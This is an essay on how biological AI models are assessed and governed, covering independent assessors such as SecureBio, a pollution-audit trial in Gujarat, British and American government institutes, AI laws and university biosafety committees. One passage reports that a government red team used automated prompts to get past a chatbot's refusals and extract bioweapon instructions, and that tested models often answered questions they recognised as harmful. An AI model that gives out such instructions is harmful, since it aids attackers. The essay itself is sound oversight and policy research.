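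SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so publicly. It also chooses its own methods. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio decided how to test it.

Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous details, and it says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. That risk exists because developers also present outside results in their own documents. OpenAI's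 safety documentation for GPT-5.5, for example, has separate entries for tests by SecureBio and by CAISI.

SecureBio also tries to stop developers from preparing a model for the test. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares how a model performs on those and on the rest. It does not give companies the answers to its private evaluations, and it forbids them from training on any of the questions.

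These are sensible rules, and the 66% refusal figure suggests that SecureBio is willing to publish bad news. But the rules bind only SecureBio, not the developer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that access varies from one developer to another, that companies often define the scope of testing, and that nothing requires them to act on what assessors find. An assessor that is free to choose its methods can still be given only a week to apply them, or the wrong version of the model to test.

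The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, presents outside assessment as a complement to a company's own process. It says outside assessors can confirm a developer's findings, add methodological independence and supply missing expertise "where appropriate". Without a legal requirement, the developer decides when outside assessment is appropriate.

This gives the developer influence even when it doesn't pay the assessor. An assessor needs another invitation to test next year's model, and it may soften a close judgement to get one without intending to be dishonest. There is no evidence that SecureBio has done this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it in any assessor.

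SecureBio also has working ties to companies it reviews. *SecureBio*, a third-party profile of the organisation, lists several biological tests that the organisation helped develop and Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. If a company's risk report relies on tests that the reviewer designed, the reviewer may be slow to notice faults in those tests. This overlap is probably unavoidable while so few people can design such tests, but it is a reason to use more than one assessor.

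SecureBio has an interest in the policy debate too, because it supports a rule that would create work for it. It wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of any AI model that the government buys or deploys, with legal protection for developers who submit to testing and fix the problems. The rule could still be a good idea. SecureBio accepts that policymakers would also have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold and what should happen next.

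### What an experiment with pollution auditors found

Researchers studying pollution audits have directly tested whether an auditor's dependence on its client changes what it reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

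In 1996, Gujarat began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants could buy an audit for less than it would cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

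The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. 3ie, which funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, puts 233 of them in the group with the new system. The other plants carried on choosing and paying their auditors. For the plants in the new system, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
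3. They sent independent technical teams to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they linked auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would not attract attention. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, a drop of 23 percentage points, and they reported pollution readings that were 50% to 70% higher.

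Some auditors worked for plants in both groups. When the researchers compared the same auditors across the two groups, they found that those who shaded their reports for plants that had hired them reported more truthfully when somebody else assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new system attracting more honest people.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most. Duflo and colleagues suggest that owners expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations.

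### How far this applies to biological AI models

The Gujarat result is a good reason not to rely on an assessor's principles alone. Gujarat's auditors also worked under rules against false reporting, but those rules did little while each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A biological AI developer that picks its own assessor, and can pick a different one next time, has similar leverage.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Unlike Gujarat's auditors under the old system, AI assessors have published unfavourable findings about companies that gave them access. They also have reputations to protect among a small group of specialists, whereas plants in Gujarat shopped for cheap audits. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

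The most important difference is that pollution is much easier to measure than the risk of a biological model. A second team can return to the same plant, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. Another laboratory could similarly check an evaluation of a biological model by re-running a random sample of the tests. This kind of check would work less well for a risk assessment, because two honest experts can disagree about how much a model would help an attacker, and no measurement can show which of them is right.

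Audits were also mandatory for Gujarat's plants, and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit one. If developers of biological AI models could decline to be assessed, assigning them a stricter assessor might lead to fewer assessments.

The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. This matters for proposals that adopt only one of the changes. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropic support for assessors is unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. A common fund would make an assessor's income less dependent on any one client. But if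 the company still chose its assessor and nobody repeated the tests, the arrangement would lack two of the features that may have made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

A fund for frontier companies would also cover few biological AI models, because most come from universities. For university models, a research funder could serve the same role as the central pool by paying for the assessment, choosing the assessor and occasionally commissioning a second team to repeat the tests. The funder could require grant recipients to cooperate, which would give the assessor access that it could not otherwise demand. This arrangement would not cover models that companies build with their own money.

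## What can government bodies test, and what can they require?

A research funder can attach conditions to its grants, but only a government could make every developer in its territory, companies included, submit a model before release. Neither Britain nor the United States does this for biological AI models. Both have institutes that know how to test AI, but the institutes rely on developers for access to unreleased models, much as SecureBio does.

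### What AISI has tested

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets early access to models through agreements that companies can refuse. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. AISI has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

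Companies take AISI seriously. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its Mythos model public, and AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it for safety. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, but they were about hacking rather than biology.

Most of AISI's published work on biology also concerns general-purpose models. Its red team used thousands of automated prompts to get past one chatbot's refusals and obtain instructions for making a biological weapon. AISI also found that, with an AI model, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

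In October 2026 AISI published two studies of biological AI models. One examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered the training data. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. The other tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. SecureBio had also tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither study appears to have been a pre-release review, but both are useful for such reviews because they bear on whether a safeguard will last once the weights or the paper are public.

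AISI seems to want to do more of this. In August 2026 it advertised for a scientist to evaluate specialised biological models and their safeguards, working with outside laboratories where necessary to check whether experiments confirm computational results. The job, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, pays up to £145,000 a year and requires Developed Vetting, a security clearance for which applicants typically need around ten years of residence in Britain. Few people understand both machine learning and protein science, and the residence requirement excludes many of them.

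### What the American institute has tested

The Biden administration set up the American institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

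CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI therefore has better access than most independent assessors.

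But the agreements are about frontier AI, and nothing published indicates that the institute has used them to test a biological AI model. The institute names biosecurity as one of its main concerns but has published little about biology. The government chose chemistry for the first benchmark from the institute's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. This benchmark is no use for testing a protein model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which Scale put to about 30 frontier models. The models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway.

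Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that the first phase of another NIST programme will test AI models in genomics, quantum science and public safety. The programme measures performance, not potential for misuse, though the two can be hard to separate in biological models.

### The 2023 threshold and the 2024 request for comment

The United States came closest to a binding rule for these models in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report on powerful models to the government, including how they protected the weights and what red-teaming had found. The reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, but for models trained mainly on biological sequence data it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

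Companies had to report, but they did not need permission to release anything. The lower threshold would also have missed many capable models. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's earlier structure predictor, took about 3 × 10^21 operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Because the order referred to companies, university laboratories may not have had to report at all. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much about how well it worked.

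In October 2024, while the order was still in force, the American institute asked the public how to assess chemical and biological AI models. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) is one of the fuller replies ("AISI" in the title is the American institute under its first name). The centre wanted scrutiny for three groups of models:

- those whose developers claim a capability of concern
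- those trained on highly sensitive biological data
- those above the 10^23 threshold, which it thought the government should revise regularly.

The first two criteria could cover a small model from a university, which the threshold alone would miss.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought that the government could not be expected to evaluate every model, because there are hundreds, perhaps thousands, and government expertise is limited. It suggested that the institute develop a standard set of tests, which the government or a third party would offer to developers. Outside assessors would do much of the work, and research grants could set aside money to pay them. The centre also expected many developers to avoid testing because of the stigma and the risk of producing hazardous information, so it thought that regulators or funders would have to give them a reason to take part.

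The institute would publish guidance for assessors and for developers choosing one, much as NIST already advises organisations on choosing a cybersecurity provider. Developers could then treat an assessor that followed the guidance as trustworthy, but the institute would not check whether assessors followed it. This is a weak point in the proposal, because developers would choose their own unverified assessors, an arrangement close to the one that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The centre preferred a system of approved assessors, if the institute had the power to create one.

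The reply also helps show what a government test might look like. A public collection called ProteinGym contains 217 datasets of laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. Scientists use them to test how well a model predicts those effects. EvolutionaryScale used the viral datasets to compare versions of ESM3 trained with and without worrying viral data. Johns Hopkins wanted all models that can generate protein or genome sequences to take a similar test, which would take few resources because the data exist and developers know the method. NIST's genomics programme could presumably include such a test.

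Some trials measure how much a chatbot helps people, compared with the internet alone. The centre thought these trials were unsuited to biological models on their own. They show whether a model makes existing knowledge easier to use, but the greater worry with a biological model is that it will produce something new. It also isn't obvious what the comparison group should be given in place of the model.

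### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on government access to AI models before release, framed around cyber capability. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. Models that score above a threshold become "covered frontier models", and their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump declined to sign it because he worried about holding back American innovation.

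A genome model would almost certainly not qualify, because it can't find flaws in software and so would do badly on a cyber benchmark, however dangerous its biological predictions were. The developer of a biological model could still offer it to the government, but this framework gives neither of them a reason to arrange that.

The order also does not give officials power to stop a release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes its statement that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with Trump, who called for "tremendous self-policing".

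Companies can feel pressure to agree to a voluntary review. Davis Wright Tremaine questions whether officials might use early access to impose informal demands or extract concessions. Officials also have other powers over AI companies. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily placed export restrictions on the company. A company that saw this might hesitate to refuse a request for access. A university that depends on federal grants might hesitate too, though officials don't seem to have asked any university for access so far.

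### Do binding laws cover a university's protein model?

Suppose a university group trains a protein model with about as much computing power as AlphaFold 2 and plans to release the weights. Several governments now have binding laws on advanced AI, but the group could probably ignore all of them.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A protein model may perform several tasks, such as predicting structures and scoring mutations, but they all belong to one field. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest two signs that a model is general-purpose, which are the use of more than 10^23 operations in training and the ability to generate language, images or video. The group's model shows neither sign. A much larger genome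 model might exceed the training threshold, but it would still generate DNA sequences, not language.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties, which include assessing and reducing severe risks, apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. It exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company selling access to a biological model could not rely on that exemption, but these duties would still apply only if it were the provider of a general-purpose model.

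California's law on frontier AI, passed in 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The group's model would use less than 1/30,000 of that amount. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Some large research universities take in more than that, but the computing threshold still excludes them. New York and Illinois also limit their laws by size or revenue, and a university's protein model is unlikely to be covered by either.

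These thresholds make sense for language models, where the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable systems, but they miss small, specialised biological models. Lowering them enough to include AlphaFold 2 would also include a great many harmless models. A better trigger would depend on the model's purpose and training data, as two of the three Johns Hopkins criteria do.

US research policy can apply to a project because of its purpose, but the July 2026 version generally does not cover purely computational work. For now, the group would decide whether to release its model, subject to anything its university, funder or journal asked of it.

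### Should governments assess before they test?

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) argued that governments should start with risk assessments of biological models, based on published research and conversations with experts, rather than with tests. It made the case in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, and wanted AISI to carry out the assessments. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the research organisation GovAI also favoured surveying published evidence first.

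Biological AI tools do different things, so a government needs a separate test for each kind. A test of whether a protein-design tool can design new toxins is no use for a tool that assembles genomes, since that tool doesn't design proteins. The testers also need the skill to use each kind of tool well.

Choosing which models to test is also hard. With frontier AI, a government can start with a few rich companies and the largest training runs, but neither approach works for biological tools. Smith and colleagues add that nobody knew which step in making a biological weapon was the greatest obstacle. A tool that reduces the number of experiments could matter more than one that designs new proteins, and the greatest obstacle may be different for a lone attacker than for a well-funded state.

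A literature-based assessment takes fewer resources than direct testing, so a government can cover many kinds of tool and find the ones that deserve more attention. Experts would then test those tools directly if the literature left important questions open. Their findings could become automated tests for later models, and a surprising automated result could prompt more expert testing. Smith and colleagues doubted that all this testing would always be worthwhile, because it is expensive and can create hazardous information.

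Much of the 2024 argument still holds two years later. CLTR and RAND have since assessed 57 tools in this way, which shows that it is feasible, though they did it outside government. Their assessment recommended testing the priority tools, as the 2024 argument would suggest. There are still far more biological models than anyone could test, so somebody has to choose among them.

The argument that testing is impractical is weaker now. The ESM3 and Evo 2 teams have tested their models on viral proteins, and Scale worked with SecureBio and several academic groups on BioRiskEval, a framework for evaluating open-weight biological models. These methods cover only some kinds of model, mainly those that work with protein or genome sequences. But Johns Hopkins singled out those kinds for testing, so a government could build on the existing methods.

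Tests have also found problems that a reviewer could easily miss by reading only the developer's paper. The paper may show that filtering the data made a model worse at viral tasks, and the reviewer might reasonably conclude that the safeguard works. The Scale collaboration and AISI had to work with the models themselves to learn that the lost ability may come back.

The approach is also limited before release, because usually nothing has been published about the model yet. A reviewer must rely on papers about similar models and on whatever the developer provides. That may be enough to dismiss a harmless model quickly. A government should now be able to test the few that look dangerous as well as read about them, at least where suitable methods exist.

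### The case for a government reviewer

Governments know things about threats that other reviewers don't. Whether a model adds much to the danger depends partly on who might use it and what they can already do. Intelligence agencies may have evidence about both, while a university scientist would probably have to guess. AISI recruits some of its staff from intelligence agencies and works with them on emerging threats.

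Governments also have facilities that few assessors could afford. The American institute coordinates its evaluations with the Departments of Defense and Energy and with intelligence agencies, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have powerful computers and staff cleared for secret work. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* supports the American plan for the institute to lead evaluations of frontier models with agencies that have expertise in biology. Officials could apply the same arrangement to biological models.

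The strongest argument for government judges is their authority. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created AISI, told reporters that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that this job belongs to democratic institutions. Unlike SecureBio, a government can require a developer to submit a model, punish one that lies, and answer to voters for the result. But a government institute has this authority only if legislators grant it, and neither AISI nor CAISI has it. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that CAISI, the American institute, lacked even permanent legal standing.

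### Money, politics and the interests of the state

The American institute is small for the work it already has. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also recommends funding the institute's biosecurity work. Without more staff, testing hundreds of biological models would take time away from the frontier systems that the institute was set up to test.

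Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 officials pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House staff had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since. Developers deciding whether to share an unreleased model would want to know who will be in charge when the results come in.

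In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

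Outsiders would struggle to tell, because the institute has stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August 2026. An assessor that publishes an awkward result, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol, gives people some reason to trust it next time. Some secrecy is justified when a finding is hazardous, but withholding all research also hides weak work and political pressure.

The institute also has two jobs that can conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to evaluate national-security risks, but also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of international standards. If its staff found that a leading American model was dangerous, the finding would give foreign regulators an argument for restricting it. This doesn't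 mean the staff would hide the finding, but a company that assesses its own model faces a similar conflict, and few people would accept the company's word alone.

Britain's government has commercial interests too. It is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing power, model credits and technical support. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will begin by detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, so it is separate from AISI and will not start by reviewing models. Still, the government would accept large contributions from two companies whose models AISI tests.

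Johns Hopkins warns that if US officials tried to get a model to produce dangerous pathogen designs, even for defence, other countries could mistake the work for a weapons programme. A university laboratory doing the same test would probably cause less alarm abroad. The centre recommends safer substitutes, such as testing a model's designs on a harmless microbe.

A national rule applies in only one country, but the tools that RAND and CLTR assessed came from 24 countries. AISI and its American counterpart run some tests together, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare methods, but this cooperation does not appear to let any government demand a model from a foreign laboratory. Governments can test foreign open-weight models once they are public, but by then nobody can recall the weights. The American institute tested GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model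 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

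## Could institutional biosafety committees review biological models?

No AI law would require the university group to submit its protein model for review, but its university may well have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). These committees review risky laboratory experiments before they start. Universities across the United States set them up because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, requires them as a condition of its grants.

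An institutional biosafety committee gets its authority from NIH's rules on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA and RNA combined or made in the laboratory. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that the rules cover an entire institution, so the committee also reviews projects that NIH does not fund. Its members are typically researchers and biosafety staff, but it must also include people from the local community.

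Training a model on viral genomes involves only computer files that describe nucleic acids, so the NIH rules don't apply to it. But many institutions have their biosafety committees review more than NIH requires, such as work with other hazardous biological materials. The Congressional Research Service notes that this is entirely at the institutions' discretion, so a university could presumably add biological AI models to its committee's work without waiting for NIH or Congress.

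An institutional review entity (IRE) has a narrower job than an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which mainly asks whether a laboratory can do the work safely. An IRE reviews the small share of research that could make a pathogen more dangerous, including through deliberate misuse. IREs get their authority from government-wide research policy, most recently the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). An IRE must have at least five members who know enough life science to review such work and have no conflict of interest with it. The policy encourages institutions to include IBC members and local people but does not require either.

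Universities organise their IBCs and IREs differently. The *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) of UNT Health, a Texas university, defines the IRE as the IBC without its community members. The two bodies share a chair and meet one after the other, and the public cannot attend the IRE's meetings. Columbia University's *IBRAC Charge* describes the IRE as a separate, ad hoc committee that reviews dangerous work alongside the IBC or another committee that deals with infectious materials. A proposal to have "the IBC" or "the IRE" review biological models would therefore give the job to quite different groups of people, depending on the university.

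### One experiment, from form to approval

Suppose a virologist applying for an NIH grant wants to test in the laboratory whether mutations suggested by a biological AI model let a virus evade antibodies.

She first fills out a form for the IBC describing the virus, the changes she plans to make and where she will work. NIH sorts organisms into four risk groups. Those in the lowest group are not associated with disease in healthy adults, and those in the highest are likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment. The committee starts from the virus's risk group and adjusts its assessment for what she plans to do to the virus.

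A biosafety professional may check the form before the committee sees it. The university then agrees with her on one of four biosafety levels. Each level has its own safety practices, protective equipment and engineering controls, and builds on the one below. The whole committee has to consider the project, because NIH does not currently let a single member approve it for the others.

The July 2026 policy adds steps, because evading immunity is one of seven outcomes that can make an experiment "dangerous gain-of-function research". The others include making a pathogen easier to transmit and changing which hosts it infects. Research with a biological agent meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving such an outcome and could seriously harm society. The government will not fund research that meets the definition. It may fund a project that could have such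 an outcome, but only after reviewers confirm that the project does not meet the full definition.

The virologist must state in writing whether her project falls into either category. If she thinks it may, she and the IRE do an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she applies. A university official certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency checks her answer for itself.

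If the agency is considering her project, she and the IRE prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. These go to the Independent Third-Party Review Body, a single panel for all federal funding agencies, which should normally respond within 90 days. It makes a recommendation, but the agency decides whether to fund the work.

After she gets the money, the IRE checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If she finds that her experiment may meet the definition of dangerous research after all, she must stop immediately and notify the IRE, the university's designated official and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise or report this, she and her university could lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

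### What would be missing for a model

Suppose the researchers who built the model want to publish it with open weights. Much of the review that the virologist goes through has no equivalent for them.

| Step | The virologist's experiment | The model that suggested the mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the hazard | Four risk groups for organisms | No official classes |
| Containing it | Four biosafety levels | No agreed levels, though managed access has a similar purpose |
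| Starting work | IBC approval | No required approval before training |
| Discovering an unexpected danger | Stop, and notify the funder within 24 hours | No equivalent duty |
| Checking compliance | IRE review at least once a year | Possible for a hosted model, of little use after an open release |
| Ending the project | Destruction of agents that are no longer needed | No way to destroy copies that others have downloaded |

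A university could fill some of these gaps fairly easily by requiring a form before training and having a committee approve or reject the plan. Several safeguards the U.S. Government lists for laboratory projects would also suit a model, including strong cybersecurity, limits on sharing information, and telling a journal about the risk before submitting a manuscript.

Containment is a harder problem. The virologist can publish her results while the virus stays in her laboratory, where an inspector can find it, but developers who publish a model's open weights release the thing that worried the committee. The committee's most important decision would therefore be whether to allow publication, and it has had little practice at this from reviewing laboratory work. Even the July policy mostly leaves publication to journals, which it encourages to consider stricter review for worrying manuscripts.

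An IRE's experience would be more relevant to judging what the model can do. The capabilities of concern that Pannu and colleagues listed overlap heavily with the seven outcomes in the policy. A committee that can judge an experiment meant to change which hosts a virus infects should also understand why a model that predicts such changes might be worrying.

### How US policy changed in 2026

The previous US policy, published in May 2024, recommended that institutions voluntarily review some computational models, which gave institutional review entities (IREs) a reason to regard models as part of their job. The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, the same month that President Trump signed an executive order calling for an end to dangerous gain-of-function research. That August, UNT Health approved an IRE charter that was still based on the 2024 policy.

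The policy dated 20 July 2026, which replaced the earlier one, does not repeat the recommendation. It prohibits purely computational research, including the use of a model to design new biological agents, only if the work involves an "entity of concern", meaning a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a threat. The policy covers the virologist's experiment because she plans to make the altered virus in the laboratory, but it does not cover the model that suggested the mutations.

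Wain-Hobson (2026) reads the computational clause the same way in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, written for a group that campaigns against risky virology research. He generally welcomes the policy and calls its section on responsibilities "radical" because it places so much of the burden on the lead scientist.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will also set up an interagency group to monitor AI in biology, including purely computational research. The group has no stated power to review a model or delay its release. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya as saying the whole biomedical research enterprise "must assess and monitor risks". For models, however, the policy assigns most of the monitoring to the government and requires little of developers.

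However, computational research that is not prohibited can still be subject to checks. Institutions with federal life-science funding must compare all their life-science research with the policy's definitions, and the policy counts bioinformatics and genomics as life science. Read literally, these rules would require a federally funded team training a genome model to consider the definitions and sign a statement. But the team could truthfully state that its work falls outside the definitions, because they cover only research "with a biological agent", such as a microbe or a toxin. The new review body may audit up to 25% of such negative statements each year, but an audit would not help if the statement was correct.

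Funding agencies could make this step more useful through their guidance, for example by adding a question about whether the project will produce a model that predicts any of the seven outcomes. Researchers would already be filling in the form, so one more question would take them little time. The university would learn about the model long before release, but someone would still have to decide what to do if the answer was "yes".

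The policy may make unreviewed models more attractive. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people see AI and biological design tools as a safer alternative to enhancing pathogens in the laboratory. Computational work can't infect laboratory staff, which is a good reason not to burden it unnecessarily. But a scientist who cannot get funding to make a virus more transmissible might get it for a model that predicts how to do so. If the scientist then released the weights, far more people could use the model than would ever have had access to the laboratory.

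### The review body and two further proposals

The agencies' deadlines, counted from 20 July, were 18 October for setting up the Independent Third-Party Review Body and 17 November for publishing guidance for institutions. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to establish their IREs. Neither the body nor the guidance appears to have been publicly announced so far. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) points out that research NIH flagged as potentially dangerous in June 2025 stays suspended until both are in place.

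The guidance will have to settle which institutions need an IRE. One passage of the policy requires an IRE only at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous research, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life-science funding. The second reading would create many more committees that could, in principle, review models, but many of them would never have reviewed a dangerous experiment.

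Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies will have an opportunity to share information with the new review body, which should give it an advantage over university committees. Its members must cover more than a dozen fields, from molecular biology and clinical medicine to cybersecurity and ethics. Machine learning is not among them, though the body can add other fields.

A Senate bill reintroduced in 2025, with a similar bill in the House, would create a stronger body, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, within the executive branch. The board would review high-risk proposals and vote on whether the agency could fund them, whereas the new review body can only make recommendations. But the board would decide only about grants, not whether a developer could release a finished model, and a company that used its own money would have no reason to apply.

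NIH is also rewriting the rules that govern IBCs. Its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes to extend the rules from engineered nucleic acids to a much wider range of biohazards, including natural human pathogens, toxins and prions. But the draft covers research "in laboratory settings", so IBCs would take on much more work without gaining authority over models. NIH invited comments until 19 October, including on any "inadvertent gaps in oversight", so biosecurity experts had a chance to argue that biological models are such a gap.

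According to a table of proposed changes from NIH (2026), one member or a small group could approve certain kinds of lower-risk research for the whole committee. This arrangement could suit models well, because a university could quickly clear a model of industrial enzymes and save full meetings for the few models that predict something like immune evasion.

### How well laboratory oversight has worked

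If IBCs and IREs are to review models, it matters how well they and their federal counterparts have reviewed experiments. Their record is hard to judge, largely because little of it is public.

In 2017 the White House issued guidance on how agencies should review research expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, developed a review process in response. HHS publicly reported only a small number of projects. It did not publish its reviewers' assessments or reveal how many projects, if any, scientists withdrew after referral for review. The website that once listed approved projects is no longer active.

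A small number of projects could mean that very little research was risky enough to need this review, or that scientists and funding officials rarely flagged their own projects. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing about the projects that reviewers never saw. A review of biological models would have the same weakness if it relied on developers to come forward.

But funders could search their grants for biological AI models instead of waiting for scientists to come forward. One NIH institute did something similar in 2014, when the government paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The institute went through its projects and sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered.

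A dispute over coronavirus research shows how much can depend on what triggers a review. NIH funded a project in which researchers put spike proteins from several coronaviruses into another bat coronavirus and found that the modified virus could infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered the project. Critics argue that both should have covered it. Others reply that the research did not make the virus more transmissible, because the original could already infect human cells. The framework's expert reviewers never had a formal chance to weigh the project's risks, because NIH had decided that the project did not qualify for their review.

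The same thing could easily happen with models. A developer might argue that its model only ranks mutations and does not design viruses, much as Google DeepMind argued that AlphaFold 3 was not a biodesign tool. Who decides whether a model meets the definition may matter more than who reviews it.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee with up to 25 voting members, examined the system in 2022 and 2023. The title of U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* sums up the board's criticism, although the campaign group is itself critical of this research. The board's report (NSABB, 2023) supports research on pathogens as critical for pandemic preparedness, and counts the deliberate misuse of information, as well as of physical products, among the risks. A model that predicts dangerous mutations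 would fit that concern even though it is not a physical product.

The July 2026 policy was meant to improve review by basing it on the possible consequences of research instead of a fixed list of pathogens. This should catch risky work on organisms that nobody thought to list, but reviewers have to rely more on their own judgement. For example, research "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) relays a news report that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules.

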